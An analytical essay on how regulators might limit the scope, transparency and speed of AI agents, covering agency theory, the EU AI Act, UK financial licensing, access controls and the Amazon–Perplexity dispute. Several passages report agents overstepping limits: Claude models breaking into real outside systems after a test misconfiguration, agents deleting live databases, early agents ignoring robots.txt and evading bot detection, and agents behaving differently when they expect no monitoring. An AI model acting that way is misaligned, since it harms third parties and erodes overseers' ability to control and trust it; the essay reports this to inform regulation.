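# Regulating the scope, transparency and speed of AI agents under competitive pressure

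## AI agents, delegation and the tools of economic regulation

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human supervision. Firms and consumers now use agents to write software, search for products, negotiate and make payments. Regulators therefore must decide how much an agent may do without asking, what other people may learn about it, and how fast it may act. Economists and lawyers have long dealt with similar questions about human intermediaries such as brokers, employees and company directors, and some of their conclusions apply to AI agents. Competition complicates these decisions because a firm that gains from moving faster also gains from looser limits.

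### What separates an agent from a chatbot and from a fixed program

Developers build most current agents around a large language model, the same kind of system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes how they add planning, which breaks a large task into smaller ones; memory, which keeps information outside the model; and tools, which connect the model to other software. With these tools, an agent can query a search engine, open a company's files or use a customer's credentials to make a payment. The agent takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step, repeating this until it reaches the goal or a stopping point that someone has set.

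A chatbot, by contrast, returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. In Kolt's example, a chatbot can supply instructions for a phishing campaign, while an agent can carry it out. In practice the two overlap. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns called at least one outside tool. A rule that applied only to products sold as "agents" would miss much agent-like activity in chatbots and cover some plain conversation in agents.

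Fixed programs also act with nobody watching, as when a bank's standing order moves money every month. But a programmer wrote the rule that the standing order follows, so when it fails, someone can trace the failure to the code. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, contrasts this with machine learning, where a computer finds the operations by trial and error on training data, and the result runs to hundreds of billions of steps that people can't currently interpret. Inputs and outputs differ too. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that Netflix's recommendation system can't suggest a financial product, whatever a viewer's habits might reveal, because its inputs and outputs are fixed. An agent accepts any request that a person can put into words, which makes it useful but also means that nobody can list in advance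 everything it will do.

Suppose a bank customer who wants to earn more on her savings and borrow for a car gives an AI agent access to her accounts. The agent compares the accounts on offer at several banks, moves her money to the best one, and then arranges the loan. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes between perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Comparing accounts needs only the first two kinds. Moving the money and arranging the loan both need action tools, and the loan also binds the customer to a contract for years and leaves a lender relying on whatever the agent put in the application. The same model can carry out all three stages, but the damage a mistake can do differs between them.

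Use of agents in 2026 is growing quickly from a small base. Genre and Parpais (2026), in *AI is gaining ground in French firms*, report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, carried out between February and April. Of firms with 20 or more employees, 67% used generative AI, and a quarter of those, or about one in six of all firms that size, used coding tools or agents. This figure probably overstates the use of agents because it includes ordinary coding assistants. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Even so, fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the latest 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users on business accounts.

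In Stein's data, action tools rose from 27% of agent-tool downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are a rough proxy for what people equip agents to do, because they count installations, lean towards developers trying things out, and are 90% for software work. The bank customer is thus slightly ahead of typical use. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports from a global survey that over half of financial firms are experimenting with agents and around 21% have gone beyond the pilot stage.

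### Delegation as a principal-agent problem

Economists would call the bank customer a principal, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. Whenever a principal delegates a task, the agent's behaviour can differ from what the principal wanted. Economists call the resulting losses, and the cost of preventing them, "agency costs". Kolt uses this theory, and the much older common law of agency, to classify what can go wrong with AI agents.

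Hidden information is part of the problem. Before the customer hands over her accounts, she has little idea whether a general-purpose assistant compares loans well. Afterwards, she can see the loan it found but can't easily tell whether a better one was available. A human agent has a legal duty to pass on facts that the principal would want to know. Kolt doubts that this duty can be applied straightforwardly to AI agents, because researchers have no settled way to establish what an AI system "knows".

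Discretion is even harder to deal with. Kolt borrows a test that Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, proposed for agents, in which the agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify the platform, the customers or the marketing, so the agent has to choose them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this with the incomplete contract, a standard idea in economics. Like a contract, the specification of an AI system's goal never covers every contingency, so although agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

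How much this matters depends on the task. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly cares about price and time, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the local school, and small errors in reporting so many preferences can add up. Moving savings to the account with the highest rate seems similar to selling a house, but the car loan seems more like buying one because the customer may care about the rate, the term, the early repayment fee and what happens if she loses her job. She may not have thought about half of these before the agent commits her.

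Delegation also raises a problem of loyalty. Human agents may put their own interests first, as when a broker steers clients towards whatever pays the highest commission. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. The more immediate conflict involves the interests of the developer, which builds the model or agent, and the deployer, which uses it in a business or service. A bank that supplies the customer's agent might prefer that she not move her savings, and it might use her financial data for marketing. If the agent passes part of the job to other agents, she knows even less about whose interests they serve.

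Employers manage all this with pay, supervision and the threat of punishment. Kolt argues that each of these works less well on software:

- **Pay.** A bonus changes an employee's behaviour because the employee wants money. An AI agent pursues whatever its training and instructions have set it to pursue. A developer could perhaps build in a financial interest, but that would manufacture the very conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Besides, many failures come from incompetence in unfamiliar situations, and a bonus doesn't fix that.
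- **Monitoring.** Agents can act too fast and in too many places for a person to follow, and sometimes in ways that a person wouldn't think to look for. If the customer had to check every comparison herself, she would save little by delegating. Other AI systems can do the watching, but they are open to the same kinds of failure.
- **Punishment.** Fines, prison and disgrace have no obvious hold on software. The principal can still switch the agent off, but a business that has come to depend on it may find this expensive.

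Hadfield and Koh partly disagree. They argue that employers monitor people because most people dislike work, but developers could in principle design an agent's reward so that it never shirks, which would make monitoring and enforcement unnecessary. This seems right about effort, but it does much less to ensure that the agent pursues the right goal. An agent that never shirks can still pursue the wrong one, and Hadfield and Koh themselves stress how hard it is to specify the right one.

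Incentives can still work, but they have to act on people and firms. A fine does not deter the customer's agent, but the bank that deployed the agent has to pay the fine and can respond by testing the agent more carefully or withdrawing it. American law already tends toward this approach. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of the common law of agency, treats computer programs as instruments of the persons who use them.

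### Why regulate, and with what

In the narrow sense, economic regulation means control over who may enter a market, what prices they may charge and how they must treat customers. Electricity and railways are the usual examples. The broad sense, which suits AI agents better, covers rules on market conduct generally, including safety laws such as the European Union's AI Act.

Hadfield traces entry control back to medieval guilds, which kept registers of the people who could practise a trade. Registration let rulers collect taxes and let guild members share the profits from excluding others. Modern registration of doctors, lawyers and securities brokers also lets the state punish misconduct by taking the registration away. Both effects matter for AI agents, since a licence that keeps out careless firms can also protect existing firms from competition.

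Why not leave the customer and her bank to agree on terms? Economists would give three main reasons.

One is externalities, the costs or benefits that fall on people outside a decision. Suppose a bank gains *b* from deploying an agent, expects the agent to cause it losses of *h*, and expects outsiders to suffer losses of *e*. The bank will deploy the agent whenever *b* > *h*, but deployment is worthwhile for society as a whole only when *b* > *h* + *e*. If *b* falls between *h* and *h* + *e*, the bank deploys the agent at a net loss to society. For instance, thousands of agents running on the same model might withdraw deposits from the same bank in the same hour. Each withdrawal could be sensible for the customer, while other depositors and borrowers bear the cost of the run. Stein lists such "agent bank runs" among the structural risks of agents, and adds that these risks are mostly theoretical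 so far.

Unequal information also puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage, because customers who can't tell a careful agent from a careless one won't pay extra for care. Regulators have the same difficulty. They can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but Hadfield notes that most of what governments know about the most advanced models comes from what the companies have chosen to disclose.

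The remaining reason is irreversible harm. Much of market law compensates people after they have suffered a loss and sued. This doesn't work if nobody can undo the harm and the firm responsible can't pay for it. Stein cites agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and warns that tools for transferring cryptocurrency can cause immediate, irreversible losses. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to step in before it is complete. When a mistake would be permanent, waiting to learn more is valuable in itself. But waiting also causes permanent losses, because customers never recover the interest they would have earned in the meantime. The argument is therefore strong for large and lasting harms, and fairly weak for a transfer that the bank can reverse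 the next morning.

Regulators have five main instruments:

- A licence makes supplying or using an agent conditional on permission, which the regulator can withdraw.
- A cap sets a ceiling on some quantity, such as the size of a payment or the number of users.
- A disclosure duty obliges a firm to give specified facts to customers, the public or the regulator.
- A tax charges a firm for an activity in proportion to how much of it the firm does.
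- Liability obliges a firm to compensate the people whom its agent harms.

Taxes and liability suit externalities because both can make the firm bear the outsiders' loss *e*. A tax requires someone to estimate the harm beforehand. Liability does not, but it requires proof of who caused the harm and a defendant with enough money. Disclosure directly addresses unequal information, provided that somebody can use what the firm discloses. Licences and caps suit irreversible harm because they act before any harm occurs, but they also block some uses that would have been harmless.

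### Scope, transparency and speed

Regulators can apply these instruments to different features of an agent. Scope is the set of decisions and actions an agent may take without further permission, which can be narrower than what it is technically able to do. The customer's agent may have the credentials to sign a loan agreement, while its scope covers only comparing accounts and moving up to €500. Transparency is what others can learn about an agent: that it is an agent, whose it is, what it did, and how it was tested. A lender who receives the loan application might want to know all of these.

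People use "speed" to mean at least three things. Operating speed is how fast an agent decides and transacts once it is in use, for example whether the customer's savings move within a second or after a day's delay. Deployment pace is how fast firms put agents to more uses or give them to more users, as when a bank offers its agent to a thousand customers in spring and to all of them by autumn. Development speed is how fast developers increase the capability of their models.

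The speed at which agents operate, the speed at which firms deploy them and the speed at which new models are developed can vary independently. A bank could hold every transfer for 24 hours and still give the agent to all its customers within a week. If a government halted the development of new models, firms would still find new uses for the existing ones, probably for years. The three speeds are linked, since a more capable model gives firms a reason to deploy faster, but evidence about one is weak evidence about another. For example, a stock exchange's ability to pause trading for five minutes shows that an operator can limit operating speed on a platform it controls. It is very little evidence that anyone could slow the laboratories that develop the models, because they compete across several countries and no single operator controls them.

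Limits on scope, transparency and speed can also substitute for one another. An agent that only reads and compares account terms can safely run as fast as the bank's computers allow. If the agent can also sign a loan, a delay before the contract takes effect gives the customer time to read it. The delay helps only if the agent's record shows her the terms.

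## Limits on what an agent may decide

A limit on scope takes certain decisions away from an agent before anything has gone wrong. There are four main ways to set one, and they differ most in who can enforce them:

- A ban rules out a use, however well the agent performs it. Legislatures pass bans, and public authorities and courts enforce them. Websites also ban agents from their own pages through their terms of service.
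- A licence reserves an activity, such as arranging loans, for approved firms. The regulator that grants it can also act against firms that operate without one.
- A cap can apply to permissions as well as amounts, for example by letting an agent read an account but not move any money. Whoever runs the system that the agent acts on can enforce a cap directly. For payments this is usually the bank, and a regulator can order the bank to do it.
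- A test-based limit allows an agent more autonomy if it does well in tests. Somebody has to choose the tests and run them, and this is often the developer itself.

Bans and licences also require somebody to decide what the agent is for, which is hard with a general-purpose product.

### Intended use in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI outright and places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as "high-risk". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, work through how the Act applies to agents. For an agent that a bank offers its customers, the questions come in roughly this order:

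1. Is the agent an "AI system"? Almost certainly. The definition covers machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, including decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings.
2. Is it high-risk? It is if it forms part of the safety equipment of a product that EU safety law already covers, or is such a product itself. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for one of eight areas in Annex III of the Act. These include education, the administration of justice and, within the area of essential services, judging whether a person is creditworthy.
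3. What must the provider of a high-risk system do? It must manage risks continuously, reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, state the accuracy figures in the instructions, and put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.
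4. What about the model underneath? Most agents run on a general-purpose model. If that model is among the most capable, its developer has separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", whatever the agent's own class. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Developers who follow the code must test the model as part of an agent, with tools attached, and must restrict or withhold it if they find the risk unacceptable.

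Annex III of the EU AI Act classifies systems by the subject of their decisions, with little regard for what the systems can do. If a bank builds an agent solely to move savings between accounts, the high-risk duties don't apply, because Annex III doesn't mention savings. The duties do apply to a program that reads loan applications and prints a credit score, although it can't move money.

Most agents are not built for a single subject. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class just by stating that its agent is meant for something else, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use it. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines that make it much harder for providers to avoid the class this way. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk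 uses in all the relevant material, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer on its own does not help if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

This closes the easiest loophole, but a developer can still stay out of the high-risk class by thoroughly excluding high-risk uses. If the bank adapts a general-purpose agent for a high-risk use, Article 25(2) makes the bank the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original developer must then provide technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. But the same exclusion can free the developer from these duties, because they don't apply if it "clearly specified" that its system should not be adapted for high-risk use. A bank that ignores the exclusion would then be responsible for a system it may not be able to inspect.

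The duties themselves also fit agents badly. Accuracy assumes a right answer, which may not exist when an agent has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local policy to allocate scarce housing assistance, an example given by Gardhouse and colleagues. The car loan from the previous section raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because a loan with a low rate and a high early repayment fee is neither correct nor incorrect. Gardhouse and colleagues think that robustness, the ability to cope with errors and surprises, comes closest to what people want from an agent, but developers find it hard to achieve.

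The Act classifies systems by intended use, which has the advantage that a firm knows before launch which rules apply. If authorities looked only at actual use, a developer could suddenly acquire new duties because a customer had started screening job applicants with its product. Gardhouse and colleagues would shift attention from the product to what happens after deployment. This would require continuous monitoring of agents, and they doubt that governments currently have the staff or expertise to do it.

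### When the bank agent needs a licence

Financial regulators usually license activities rather than products, so they can partly avoid the question of what an agent is for. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out its expectations for banks, technology companies and social media platforms. It followed a joint statement in October, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), in which four UK regulators explained how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

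The FCA distinguishes between agents that give information and agents that act, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026). Once an agent initiates transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, the firm must work out which of those activities need authorisation. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists activities that may need it, including payment services, credit broking, financial advice, financial promotions and some information services.

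An agent that compares published interest rates for the customer who wants a car loan and more interest on her savings only gives her information, and the firm behind it probably needs no authorisation. If the agent also logs in to her accounts at other banks to collect her balances, the firm may already be providing a regulated information service, so the line between informing and acting is not quite exact. The case is clearer when the agent moves her savings. Buckingham Capital Consulting, a consultancy that advises firms on such questions, lists initiating payments from accounts held elsewhere among the services that may already require authorisation under the UK's 2017 payment regulations. Arranging the car loan looks like credit broking, a separate activity that may need its own permission.

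Who needs the authorisation depends on who provides the service:

- If her bank runs the agent, the bank is already authorised, though it should check that its permissions cover arranging loans from other lenders. It stays responsible even if it bought the agent from someone else, and its senior managers answer for the systems in their areas.
- If a technology company offers her the same agent directly, the company probably needs authorisation before the first transfer. Calling itself a technology provider makes no difference, because Parliament sets the boundary.
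- If the technology company only supplies software to the bank and provides no regulated service itself, it may stay outside the rules, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting.

Agents also change after launch. A company could start with a comparison tool and later add a payment button. The FCA expects this and warns that some products will come to need authorisation as they develop. It plans to keep assessing services as they change, and it can intervene against firms that provide regulated services without permission. This approach has an advantage over classifying agents by intended use, but the FCA still has to notice the change.

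Albu reports that the FCA also expects banks and lenders dealing with an agent to work out how they will recognise it, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It asks them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls.

Some of the law that applies to agents was written for people. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the UK's rules for checking a payer's identity assume that a human starts each payment. It adds that when an agent's payment goes wrong, it is unclear whether the consumer, the developer, the payment company or the merchant is liable. Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026) reports that the FCA announced in March that it would consider whether payment rules need to change for agents. Financial rules also leave a gap around general-purpose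 chatbots, which many people may consult about money without involving a financial firm. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* reports that the FCA's Mills has asked the government to examine whether the use of models such as ChatGPT and Claude should come under financial rules.

### Instructions and access controls

A licence determines which firm may offer the agent. The firm still has to keep the agent within its scope, which it can do in two very different ways. Suppose the bank wants its agent to transfer no more than €500 at a time. It can write that limit into the agent's instructions, or it can give the agent its own login and program the payment system to reject any larger transfer from that login.

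The model reads the instruction as text, along with the customer's requests, the web pages it visits and everything else it is given. A good model will usually follow the instruction, but may lose track of it during a long task, misjudge whether it applies, or come across a page where someone has planted contrary instructions. The payment system only checks a number, so what the agent has read or concluded doesn't affect the check.

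Websites have tried to limit automated visitors with both voluntary rules and technical barriers. For decades they have used a file called robots.txt to tell these visitors which pages to stay away from, and compliance is voluntary. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that most scrapers (programs that copy data from web pages) respected the file, and still do, but some early AI agents ignored it. Technical barriers can only treat agents differently from people if they can tell them apart, so they look for signs of automation such as inhuman request rates. Early AI agents got past these barriers by hiding the signs, and newer agents are even harder to detect because they can operate an ordinary browser in which the user has already logged in.

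An agent that may send €500 per transfer can send €2,000 in four transfers, so a cap on single payments needs a cap on the daily total as well. A daily cap limits losses for each customer but not across customers. If 100,000 customers use the same agent, each with a daily limit of €500, a shared error can move €50 million in a day while every account stays within its limit. To control that risk, the bank would have to cap the combined total for all its agents, and a regulator worried about the whole banking system would have to look at totals across banks.

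Access controls can also fail when someone sets them up wrongly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, August 2026; The Indian Express, September 2026).

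In Anthropic's cases, the test environment was supposed to be the main limit on the models. When it failed, outside companies were protected only by the models' own judgement about where they were, which wasn't good enough. These were tests of hacking ability that required the models to break into systems, so they are weak evidence about how often a bank's agent would overstep. But they are a reason to use more than one access control. If the agent's login has no authority to sign loans, and the lender separately asks the customer to confirm, one misconfigured server won't be enough to commit her to a contract.

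### Measuring and capping agency

Another approach is to limit the agent's tendency to act independently. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, call this tendency "agency" and propose that regulators measure and cap it. They treat it as separate from intelligence, so a very capable model could still have low agency. They divide it into three dimensions:

- preference rigidity, meaning how consistently the system keeps to its own preferences and ways of deciding, whatever the task;
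- independent operation, meaning how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking;
- goal persistence, meaning how long it keeps pursuing a goal by new routes when earlier ones fail.

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect from these numbers what a chatbot had inferred about its user's age, gender, education and social status. They could also change these inferences by shifting the numbers. Boddy and Joseph want to do the same for agency. If *h* is the list of numbers at some layer, and *v* is the direction in which those numbers move when the model becomes more persistent, the software replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*. Another probe measures the new level of persistence, and a controller adjusts α until the measurement matches a chosen target between −1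 and 1.

If this worked, a regulator could set the target. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, to make it reliable. They also propose compulsory tests before release, like crash tests for cars, and lower limits on agency in sensitive industries. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher agency, and governments could set an absolute ceiling to prevent society-wide risks.

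I would stress the "if", as Boddy and Joseph do. Their short paper reports no experiments, and they describe the three dimensions as a starting point.

Measuring an agent's persistence with a probe is likely to be difficult. Researchers can train a probe for a user's age on known answers, but a probe for persistence depends on scenarios that somebody has to write and label. Boddy and Joseph define one unit of α by how far it shifts the probe's reading on a set of calibration tasks. They expect the scale to mean the same thing across models, but this has not yet been shown. The probes also need access to the model's internals, which outside regulators often lack.

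Agency also depends partly on the software around the model, so a regulator who measured only the model would miss part of it. For example, a model that tends to stop early becomes persistent if a short program restarts it every time it stops.

Test results may not carry over to real use. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but when the Wall Street Journal tried the same system at its headquarters, the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research in which agents appeared to follow instructions when they expected monitoring and behaved differently otherwise. A bank that raised its agent's spending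 limit after a good test would need to consider that the agent might do worse in a new setting or behave differently when it didn't expect monitoring.

Even an accurate agency score would not directly limit the damage an agent can do. An agent that constantly asks for clarification can still empty an account if it has permission to and misunderstands the reply. For now, caps on permissions seem more dependable than scores, because a bank can check a cap without knowing anything about the model's internals.

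### The case against tight limits

Every limit discussed so far also blocks some useful work, and the firms that set or influence limits may gain from that. A bank that pays little interest on savings benefits when its customers don't move their money. If it is allowed to refuse payments instructed by agents, it can cite fraud and keep the deposits. Licensing also favours established banks, which are already authorised.

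*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses who should control an agent's access to a user's account. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges she already has. She can revoke the delegation at any time. The agent acts as her representative, not as a new account holder, and can do nothing she couldn't do herself. The right therefore concerns only how she uses her account.

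Zhang and Xu argue that a platform creates a hold-up problem if it controls access. After an agent company has spent money adapting its product to the platform, the platform can block it or demand a share of the gains. The company expects this and invests less. Their model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds as the parties join in every possible order. In a much simplified version, the user, the agent company and the platform must all agree before anything can happen. Each then gets a third of the gains, so the agent company will spend an extra euro only if it creates more than three euros of value. If the user has a right to delegate and the platform can't block her, she and the agent company each get half, so the company will spend the extra euro if it creates more than two euros of value.

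Giving users full control also creates risks, because an agent company doesn't bear all the harm from overloaded servers, leaked data or weakened fraud checks, and so spends too little on preventing it. This is the externality problem from the previous section. Zhang and Xu propose "certified delegation", in which an agent that meets verifiable standards, such as explicit authorisation, audit records and limits on how often it sends requests, gets protected access, while the platform may refuse any other agent. They find that the best arrangement depends on the setting, and that platform control works better where privacy, identity protection or harm to third parties matters most. In their simulations, certified delegation reduces losses relative to both alternatives, but the numbers are illustrative and not estimates of any real market. Certification could itself become a barrier if only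 large companies can afford it.

Pattison and colleagues argue from the consumer's side that someone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent. Such agents could compare prices, challenge unfair charges, cancel subscriptions and help people switch providers. They could also give ordinary people the kind of help that mostly wealthy people now get from brokers and personal assistants. But existing law and terms of service let platforms block agents almost at will, often secretly, and treat a customer's agent like a malicious bot.

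They argue that agents should identify themselves and their purpose, that platforms should publish how they treat agents, and that any restriction on access should address a concrete harm by the least restrictive means. For example, a website that agents are overloading could limit the rate of requests instead of banning agents.

Much of the benefit they describe is still a forecast, and one of them works for an AI company, Imbue. But the argument about motives is persuasive when whoever sets the limit competes with the agent or profits from the customer's inertia. It is much weaker against a €500 cap that the customer chose herself, or against a rule that stops any agent, including the bank's own, from signing a loan without her.

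### Amazon and Perplexity

The dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows how hard it can be to separate these motives. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers for analysis, and receives instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

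Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Perplexity responded that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

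In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that temporarily barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, then overturned it on 4 August. It reasoned that the anti-hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, and that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant as her tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

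The ruling is narrow. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and Amazon can still enforce its terms of service as a contract. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacts a website from its developer's own servers, so developers now have a legal reason to run agents through the user's own browser, where they are hardest to recognise.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the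 product.

Amazon objects to Muse on both security and commercial grounds. It complains that the agent doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, and that it bypasses the personalised recommendations on Amazon's shopping pages. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment details. Under Pattison and colleagues' principles, Amazon could fairly require Muse to identify itself, but the loss of personalised recommendations would be a poor reason to block it. As of late September 2026, the injunction against Perplexity was no longer in force, Amazon's lawsuit was continuing on the amended complaint, and Muse remained blocked.

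## Requiring human approval of an agent's decisions

A limit on an agent's scope can require a person to approve a decision rather than forbid the agent from making it. For example, a lender might ask a customer to confirm a car loan that her agent has arranged. This lets the agent do most of the work while a person stays responsible. Whether it is a good compromise depends on how carefully the person checks the decision before agreeing, and on how much time and effort checking takes.

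### Forms of approval

A firm can involve people at four different points:

- Approval before each action. The agent proposes a step and waits for a person to accept it.
- Approval of selected actions. The agent works alone until it reaches a step that needs consent, such as signing a contract.
- Supervision with the power to stop. The agent doesn't wait, but somebody watches and can interrupt it.
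- Review afterwards. A person examines finished decisions and corrects those that are still correctable.

Further down this list, people have less work to do but can prevent less. If the bank reviews car loans only afterwards, it may find a bad contract the next morning, after the customer has bought the car.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes two ways to select the actions that need approval. A checkpoint pauses the agent at the same step every time, whatever it has produced. With escalation, the agent decides when to stop and ask, for instance when it has low confidence in an answer. An auditor can verify checkpoints in advance. Escalation can catch situations nobody anticipated, but only if the agent recognises them. Safin and Balta also stress that approval does not change whether an action can be reversed. For example, a payment is just as hard to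 recover after a person has approved it.

### What Articles 14 and 22 require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but not human approval of each decision. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. The safe state matters for agents because they can be stopped partway through a task. For example, if a supervisor stops a bank's agent after it has closed a customer's old savings account but before it has opened a new one, the customer may be left without a savings account.

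Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context. It requires approval before action only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For a credit-scoring agent, supervision with a stop button might well be enough.

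Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a bank that expects its staff to clear hundreds of cases an hour causes much of the bias itself. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that ordinary compliance tests don't suit a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can press the stop button to see if it works, but it is much harder to check whether the overseer would know when to press it. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the oversight duties fit agents badly, because agents are meant to run largely without people.

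Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), predates the EU's AI Act and applies whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So if a lender's software rejects a loan application, the applicant can probably have a person review it, but has to request the review.

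Article 22 doesn't specify how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The UK's version goes further in its wording. It counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*. In principle, a person's signature alone is therefore not enough, although somebody still has to judge whether the person's involvement was meaningful.

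The EU's rule could still change. The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign network EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a first compromise draft among member states left this proposal out. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and negotiations with the European Parliament were to follow.

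### California's rule on dismissals

California has a more specific rule for decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system for these decisions. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, using either the data behind it or other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If that person can't corroborate the result or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

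The employee must receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a human reviewed the decision. Once someone shows in a legal proceeding that the employer used a system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

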